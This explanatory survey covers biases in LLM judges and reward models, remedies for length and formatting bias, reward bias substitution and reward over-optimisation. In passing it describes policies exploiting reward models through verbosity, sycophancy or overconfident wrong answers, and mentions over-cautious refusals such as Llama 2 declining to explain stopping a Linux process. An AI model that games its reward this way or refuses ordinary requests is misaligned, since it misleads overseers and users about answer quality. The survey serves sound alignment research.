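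The human figures in this comparison come from only two annotators, Soumik and a volunteer. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance. Soumik excluded a third annotator, who had chosen "Response 1" every time. The stated margin of error is plus or minus 13 percentage points, but that treats the 60 verdicts as independent when they come from two people reading the same pairs. A gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's would probably still appear in a larger study. Llama's raw figure is only just outside the margin.

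The judges may prefer markdown partly because it makes some answers easier to read, so the test does not show that this preference is always a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on mathematics questions (+1.00), but their scores fell to +0.25 and 0 on creative writing. Headers and lists are more useful in a technical explanation than in a story. Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people's preferences vary in the same way.

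The results for length were more mixed. Three judges preferred the padded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five still favoured length when it was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

When both answers were identical, Soumik found almost no position bias, and no judge's score for either position exceeded 0.04. But identical answers are an easy case, because the judge can see that they are the same. On 400 real comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of model answers with human preference labels, Soumik ran each judge in both orders and counted a tie if its two verdicts differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties rose from 12 to 54, so the order of the answers, or chance variation between runs, still changed about one verdict in ten. Soumik also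 cites a 2026 benchmark on which eight of nine judges tended to pick the first answer regardless of its content.

### Choosing models by judged scores

A bias in the judge does the most damage when developers train towards it. In the AlpacaEval table of March 2024, a fine-tuned Mistral model from the company Snorkel had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4 and 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus. Snorkel's model kept the best of 16 attempts at each answer, and its answers were nearly twice as long as GPT-4's. After length control, its win rate fell to 30.0%, while GPT-4 rose to 38.1% and Claude 3 Opus to 40.4%, and one version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places.

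Lambert gives two further examples from that year. The Direct Nash Optimization paper, on a training method based on pairwise preferences, reported that a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Lambert thinks no model of that size could then beat GPT-4 across a broad set of tests. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* reported scores that he considers unrealistically strong for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. But wordier models could also do well with people. Starling Beta, another small model from 2024, became wordier through RLHF too, and human voters moved it up ten places on Arena.

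LLM judges also produced the chat scores that, by Lambert's account, the Allen Institute for AI passed over when it chose the final Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) shows that such scores can fall while others rise. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, raised Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 23.3 to 57.9 and its score on a coding benchmark from 49.6 to 54.7, but its chat score on length-controlled AlpacaEval fell from 69.7 to 59.8. For the 32B reasoning model, a longer run of the same training raised the AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1 and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1. Repeated runs typically differed by just over one point on AlpacaEval, so drops of this size are unlikely to be noise.

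The selection rule for the Instruct models was less stark than Lambert's summary. The developers ranked candidates by average benchmark score. In a tie, they gave more weight to tests on which longer answers do not help. They then examined answer length and tried the models by hand, a step they call a "vibe test". AlpacaEval was the only chat benchmark among the 20 results reported for these models, so large gains in mathematics could easily outweigh a lower AlpacaEval score.

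A lower judged score can still be a warning. When the Olmo team trained a model only to follow checkable instructions, such as limits on format, its AlpacaEval score fell as its instruction-following score rose. Mixing in other tasks, including chat answers scored by an LLM judge, kept both scores high. The team credits the judge's reward with keeping the chat answers well formed. But the judges used in training and testing may simply reward the same features, and AlpacaEval scores can't show which explanation is right.

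### Which corrections work, and on which judges?

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge. In the simplest, the judge was asked only for a verdict. In others, it reasoned step by step first, scored each answer on five criteria, or judged the pair in both orders, with a disagreement counted as a tie. Soumik also tried repeated votes, panels of different models, reference answers and combinations of these methods. The "combined" method in the table uses step-by-step reasoning, the five criteria and both orders. The MT-Bench figures are the percentage of verdicts that matched people's labels. LLMBar consists of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal.

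| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |

The combined method's gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant in both of Soumik's analyses after correction for 20 comparisons. Part of Flash's gain probably comes from calling more ties. It called 4% of the pairs ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method, which is closer to the 24% that people called ties. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong. Judging in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy on that benchmark.

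The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, but its preference for markdown also rose, from +0.68 to +0.73. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the markdown preference to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, it also gave GPT-4o, which had been nearly neutral on length, a clear preference for longer answers (+0.26). None of the methods reduced length bias in all the judges. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging, or telling the judge to ignore them, but neither was among the nine methods.

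These tests ran from April to June 2025, so they include none of the judges that developers adopted in 2026. Length control is still in use, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports AlpacaEval results with and without it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that LLM judges' preferences between long answers with citations differed substantially from people's. On some datasets, these newer judges still appeared to respond to superficial features such as an answer's length or the year of a cited work, while on others they were closer to people. A length correction fitted on one kind of question may therefore not suit another.

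Simple instructions can still help with other faults. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 was too lenient when it judged suggestions for improving software interfaces. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgements raised its agreement with people from 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59, compared with 0.72 between human experts. The test concerned leniency, so it does not show that a similar instruction would reduce a preference for markdown.

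The wording of the prompt and the rating scale can matter as much as the choice of judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 240 judge designs on rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Most came close to human ratings, and only 7% were off by more than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Even so, a comparison that used only one design could rank models largely by its quirks. Ratings of chat answers depend more on taste than ratings of single sentences do, so developers have good reason to check whether a ranking stays the same when they change the prompt or judge. They can use Soumik's public pairs to measure a new judge's preference for markdown, but they would need many more than two annotators to find out how far that preference differs from people's.

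## Can a preference for length or formatting be removed from the reward?

A reward model scores answers during training, much as an LLM judge does during evaluation. If it scores long or heavily formatted answers too highly, the policy learns to write them, and style control on a leaderboard comes too late to prevent this. Developers have therefore tried to remove the preference for length and formatting from the reward. They can usually weaken it, but showing that they haven't damaged something else in the process is much harder.

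### From labels to reward model to policy

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined length at every stage of the pipeline. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack Exchange, which uses upvotes on technical answers as labels; and RLCD, which consists of conversations with machine-made labels.

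| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
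| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the fourth row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit, which probably explains why more of the gain there came from other features. For the last row, they discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. This policy did about as well as the one trained with the learned reward.

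Those win rates come from language-model judges, which may favour longer answers. But length alone does not explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. The policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, or 53% when trained without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to write more descriptively to reach the target length.

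The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the rewards depended heavily on length. To find out why, the researchers tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. The gap stayed near zero on most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. Where the gap was wide, the longer answer usually had the higher score, even when annotators had chosen the shorter one. The reward model seems to have learned the easy rule that longer answers are better from a minority of pairs and applied it everywhere.

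Recent reward models depend on length much less. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured correlations between length and reward of −0.06 to +0.13 in four recent models, also by comparing answers to the same prompt. The comparison with the 2023 results is rough because the prompts and answers differ.

### Five features, changed one at a time

As with votes, a correlation does not isolate the effect of length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out side effects of the rewriting. Four reward models and three LLM judges evaluated the pairs, and three people judged each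 of 100 pairs per feature.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Their preference for lists, however, mostly reproduced a human one. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it too, and the models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of those pairs.

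All four reward models were trained on Skywork's public collection of preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, close to even. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Training seems to have turned a weak pattern in the labels into a strong one in the reward, as with length in 2023.

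### How the main remedies work

The simplest remedy is a length penalty, which charges the policy for every token:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · length(y)

If the length penalty λ is 1 point per 100 tokens, a 300-token answer must score 2 points more than a 100-token answer before the penalty to end up with the same reward. When Singhal and colleagues tried a variant of this penalty, training failed on WebGPT and Stack Exchange because the reward never rose. On RLCD, it cut the mean length from 94 to 72 tokens, but the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons against the policy from ordinary training. A fixed penalty also treats a question about a date and a request for a business plan the same way, although the plan needs a longer answer.

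Other methods estimate the length correction from data. The developer can regress reward on length and subtract g · length from each score, where g is the fitted coefficient. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Fein and colleagues (2026) compare the reward model's internal activations for long and short answers to the same prompt, then remove the direction that separates them. Like style control, these corrections can also remove credit that longer answers deserve for their additional content.

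A third approach splits the reward model's score into two outputs, called heads. ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains one head to correlate with length and the other not to, then keeps only the second. In the original tests, its policies scored higher than those from an ordinary reward model at the same answer length. Bu and colleagues (2025) tried ODIN on WebGPT and found no advantage, with 28% wins and 31% losses, though they did not match the answers for length. They also found that a two-head model more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators wanted the longer answer. Their own version keeps the length head and varies its weight with the prompt. It won 37% of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 28%.

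With DPO, developers have to correct the implicit reward in the loss, β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). This reward is a sum over the answer's tokens, so it can grow with length. If training makes every token 1% more probable, the log ratio rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer and about 3 for a 300-token answer. R-DPO (2024), by Park and colleagues, adds a length penalty to the loss. SimPO (2024), by Meng and colleagues, instead divides by the number of tokens, so a long answer doesn't gain from having more terms in the sum. SimPO also drops the starting model π₀ from the formula, which removes a safeguard against drifting too far from that model.

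Developers can also change the preference pairs. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the policy trained on the remaining pairs averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with the old one. But on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so a reward model can depend on length even when its training data are balanced.

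Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the training data instead. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. A reward model that favours jargon may score the rejected answer higher, and training on the pair then corrects this. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while average scores on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, hardly changed.

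However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. This is likely because the feature appears only in the losing answer of each pair, so the reward model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. The study also did not train a policy on the corrected scores, so it does not show how one would behave.

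### The gap between checking and training

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. If the correction sets the correlation between reward and length to zero on that set, the check will find no correlation. But training then produces a policy that writes different answers, and the correlation can return if those answers combine features in other ways.

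Park and colleagues saw this happen with DPO. The implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on answers like those in the training data, but substantially on answers from the trained policy. Even with their length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward on the policy's answers in 11 of 12 settings.

Lamparth and colleagues classify what a correction does by comparing a policy from the original reward with one from the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality changed, and whether any unwanted feature other than the target changed.

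| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The name "reward bias substitution" refers to the last two cells on the right. The policy can no longer gain reward through length, so training shifts it toward another feature that the reward model overvalues. A correction may also fall in a different cell if researchers estimate it on different audit data, such as labels from LLM judges instead of people.

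Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed audit set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. Their proof uses a reward model whose score is the sum of three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality, and a correction that removes length. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, so every statistic computed on it is fixed. The result of training still depends on how the features are correlated in the starting model's answers. The correction helps if that model's longer answers tend to be worse, because rewarding length was lowering quality, and does harm if they tend to be better.

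In this example, the correction changes the average of each of the other features by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. With β at 1, four starting models give four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
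| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the third row, although one would expect it to rise if it were replacing length. The result still counts as "substitution" because the definition includes any change in another unwanted feature, in either direction.

The proof also assumes that the audit answers do not come from the starting model. If they do, a developer who knows β can estimate how the trained policy will behave by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy writes answers that the starting model rarely produced.

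Tests that only count correct rankings also can't detect a change in the scale of the reward. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but the effect on training is the same as doubling β, and the policy moves less from its starting point. A change in the policy may then come from the new scale rather than from the removal of a bias.

### Two published corrections under selection

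Lamparth and colleagues tested the methods of Huang and Fein with best-of-n, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers. Llama 3.2 1B generated 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models, four recent and one older, picked from them with and without each correction.

On AlpacaEval prompts, Huang's curve reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the five models, the correlation went from positive to negative, which means they now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards.

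The effects on the chosen answers were small. With length controlled, answers chosen by reward models corrected with Huang's method won 48.2% to 51.2% of comparisons with those chosen by the uncorrected models. Two of the five models did significantly worse after correction and two significantly better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein's method did better with four models, where its choices won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons, but they won only 46.2% with the fifth. Fein and Lamparth helped to develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

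### A length penalty on Llama 3.2 3B

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so Lamparth and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward per 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and TriviaQA, which asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. On TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct. The last row of the table gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

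| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but with λ at 8 the model was wrong far more often on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Neither problem appeared in training without a penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Someone who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems and called the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. They cite earlier findings that reward models give higher scores to confident answers and sometimes penalise correct answers that hedge. Hedging takes up tokens,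 so a length penalty discourages it further.

The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for 0.04. The researchers did not test whether the policy was earning more reward by sounding confident. They also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy too, though they think refusals are an unlikely cause.

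The experiment also left little length bias to correct. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the evidence of harm was borderline. The harm was clear at λ = 8, when answers were shorter than the starting model's. Results also varied widely between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52 at λ = 8.

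An experiment with one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts can show that a standard penalty may do damage that the usual checks miss, but not how often this happens or whether larger models react in the same way. Miao and colleagues (2025) offer some support from three other models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to which they applied a similar penalty. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessively cautious refusals. However, they did not compare the number of refusals with that of a policy trained without the penalty.

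### Length and sycophancy

A length penalty could also affect sycophancy if agreeing with the user takes fewer words than disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and agreement in 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The Reddit community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case. An LLM judge labelled whether each answer endorsed what the poster had done.

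Endorsing answers were on average 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 109 to 140). But when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the author, that verdict was not reliably associated with the length of the open-ended answer. The link between length and sycophancy therefore depends on how sycophancy is measured.

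Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that a policy that learned to exploit a reward model through either verbosity or sycophancy also became more prone to the other. In the Llama experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. Length and sycophancy are related, but nobody can yet predict whether shortening a model's answers will make it more or less sycophantic.

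### Thirty remedies and a stricter test

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for Huang's and Fein's methods that evidence comes from the new best-of-n tests. Another 12 reported better policies but did not measure a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None established success as the table of outcomes defines it.

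Because measurements are missing, this finding does not show that 30 remedies failed. Many of the 12 may well have worked. Even the five had mixed results. For example, Singhal's balanced data helped on Stack Exchange but hurt on RLCD.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the answers it leads to. Researchers should use the corrected reward in best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning, starting from at least two models of different origin, and report the changes in quality and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report how much the scores vary before and after the correction, which would reveal a change of scale.

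If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something that made answers better, and adjusting its strength will not help.

A second theorem shows that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome, but it assumes that researchers know the true quality of the answers and which features are unwanted. In practice they need a substitute for quality. In the Llama experiment, researchers would have missed the harm if they had used MMLU instead of TriviaQA. They also have to decide which features to track. Because the method compares only averages, a policy that became overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others could pass. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a perfect result would rule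 out substitution only among the features that researchers measured.

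## Why can more training against a reward model make answers worse?

A reward model's score is an estimate of quality. Early in training, answers that score higher are usually better. Later, the policy drifts towards answers that score well for reasons other than quality, and quality levels off or falls while the score keeps rising. This over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

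Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* lists symptoms of over-optimisation in early chat models, including stock phrases such as "Certainly!", repetition, constant apologies and, in one extreme case, an answer that kept repeating the word "JavaScript". In 2023 Llama 2 Chat also refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process, but Lambert thinks such refusals mostly reflect how cautious developers were at the time, rather than RLHF itself.

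Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, so a developer can detect the problem with held-out data. An over-optimised policy earns high scores from the reward model even on new prompts, so the developer needs another measure of quality to detect the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is performance on a finite sample. The two problems can occur together, because a reward model that overfits its preference pairs gives the policy more errors to exploit.

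### A gold reward model in place of people

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need reliable judgements of quality at many points in training, which would be very expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

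They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored its answers with both that proxy and the gold reward model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and fell more gradually.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once left it unchanged. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model.

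### The fitted laws

Gao and colleagues measured that distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. They fitted a different formula for each method, where R is the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a determines the early gains and b the later decline. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so it can be calculated without training.

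Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.3 in the best-of-n law. These values are only illustrative, but they show how the gain changes as n grows:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), or 1.67. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.8 and about 43 samples. Picking from 1,000 answers gives only slightly better answers than picking from four. At twice the peak distance, the gain falls to zero.

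Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold at the very start of training. The gain it predicts peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for a given gain. Lambert estimates that it used about ten times as much KL divergence in these experiments. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too high or needlessly low for another. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of d, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

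### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy explains why the gains are smaller than the proxy predicts, but not why they reverse. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If an answer's proxy score is s points above average, its expected quality is above average by:

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

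If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 points above average on the proxy are 1 point better on average, and answers that score 4 points above are 2 points better. Only half of each increase in proxy score reflects better quality, but expected quality never falls as the score rises.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may score length highly even where extra length no longer helps. A correlation can also mislead without any change in the data. Informative answers tend to be long, but a policy can write longer answers without making them more informative. Both explanations fit the curves, but the experiment did not test them separately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, and warned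 that the laws might break down for models that could.

Anthropic tested for over-optimisation without a gold model. As Lambert describes it, the company split its preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy's answers with both. If the score from the reward model used in training rises faster than the other score, the policy is exploiting errors that only that reward model makes.

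The test uses real human preferences, but it can miss errors that both reward models share. If annotators in both halves favoured confident answers regardless of accuracy, both reward models could learn the same bias, and their scores would rise together. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a fresh human evaluation.

### DPO can over-optimise without a reward model

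DPO has no separate reward model, but training can still raise its implicit reward after the answers have stopped improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to the human answers in the dataset. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate, but did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

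More recent models show the same pattern. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. With DPO, each model's AlpacaEval win rate against its own starting version rose for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped sharply.

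One possible reason is that the DPO loss can improve while both answers in a pair become less likely. Suppose each starts with a probability of 4%, and training lowers the chosen answer to 2% and the rejected one to 0.5%. With the KL weight β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. But the two answers together have lost 5.5 percentage points of probability, which must go to other answers. The loss on this pair doesn't measure whether those answers are good.

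Whether those other answers are a danger depends on coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the answers that a policy is likely to give. For one prompt, Barla and colleagues measure it with this sum over all possible answers y:

C = sum of π(y)² / π_data(y)

Here π is the policy and π_data is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. A lower coefficient C means better coverage. If the dataset's answers are A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, a policy that always gives answer A has a coefficient of 1/0.9, or 1.1. A policy that always gives answer C has a coefficient of 100, because the data contain little evidence about that answer.

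The known guarantees for DPO depend on the worst coverage coefficient among all the policies that training could produce. Even if A is the best answer and the data cover it well, a few misleading labels on C could lead the policy to choose C. The guarantee for a method that avoids over-optimisation in this theoretical sense depends only on how well the data cover the good policy it is compared with.

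### How on-policy data help

Developers can improve coverage by generating new answers from the current policy, having them labelled and training again. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can work even without a method for seeking out unfamiliar answers. Training on a large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the target. The next batch then contains more of the answers that matter, so training on it improves the policy more.

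The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy belongs to a simple mathematical family which includes the target, and that labels are drawn from the true preferences. Here C is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance R of it, and ε is the acceptable error. In the worst case, any method restricted to answers from the starting model needs a number of comparisons that grows like C/ε². On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε).

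With C at 1,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, the first formula gives 100,000 and the second about 3,900. The formulas leave out constants and some other factors, so these figures show how the requirements grow, not how many labels a real project would need. Both approaches still need an initial batch that grows with C. If the starting model almost never writes good answers, its first samples contain little information about them.

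Kim and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts with a policy of roughly a billion parameters, using a larger reward model to label the pairs. One version generated new answers in each of five rounds, while the other trained for five epochs on the answers from the first round. The first kept improving, but the second levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three epochs of ordinary DPO. With new answers in each round, the win rate was 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third. Without the length correction, the third-round win rate was 43.5%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary DPO, so the advantage does not depend on the correction.

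New answers do not help if training also removes the restraint on the policy. REBEL, a method that trains the policy to match differences in reward, measures each round's KL divergence from the previous policy instead of the original one. Suppose the starting model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, the reward model scores B higher by 2, and β is 1. One round raises B to 45%, two to 86% and five to more than 99.9%. K rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by K.

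In the chat experiment, REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A variant that subtracted some of the reward already built into the policy kept improving and reached 44.1%. The final difference is small, but it is in the direction Kim and colleagues predicted.

In these experiments a fixed reward model labelled every new batch, so training added new answers but no new human judgements. Better coverage from on-policy data lets the policy learn the reward model's preferences more accurately, including any mistaken ones, so on-policy data solve only part of the problem.

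### The KL penalty, early stopping and new labels

Lambert calls the KL penalty the main remedy in practice. It keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model is more likely to be reliable, but it also limits improvement. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, a larger penalty made training settle earlier but did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, so its effect was much like stopping early. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

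Early stopping takes little extra work if the developer knows when to stop. However, the reward model's score keeps rising after answer quality peaks, so the developer can't use it to choose a stopping point. The DPO loss is not much more useful. When Barla and colleagues stopped DPO at the lowest loss on held-out pairs, they got a worse policy than one from another point in the run. The developer can instead have people judge several versions of the policy, but this requires the human labour that the reward model was meant to avoid.

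Collecting new human labels during training addresses the problem more directly. The developer trains a new reward model on answers from the current policy, which corrects errors on those answers before training continues. If k rounds of reinforcement learning cover a total distance d, the 2022 law becomes:

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

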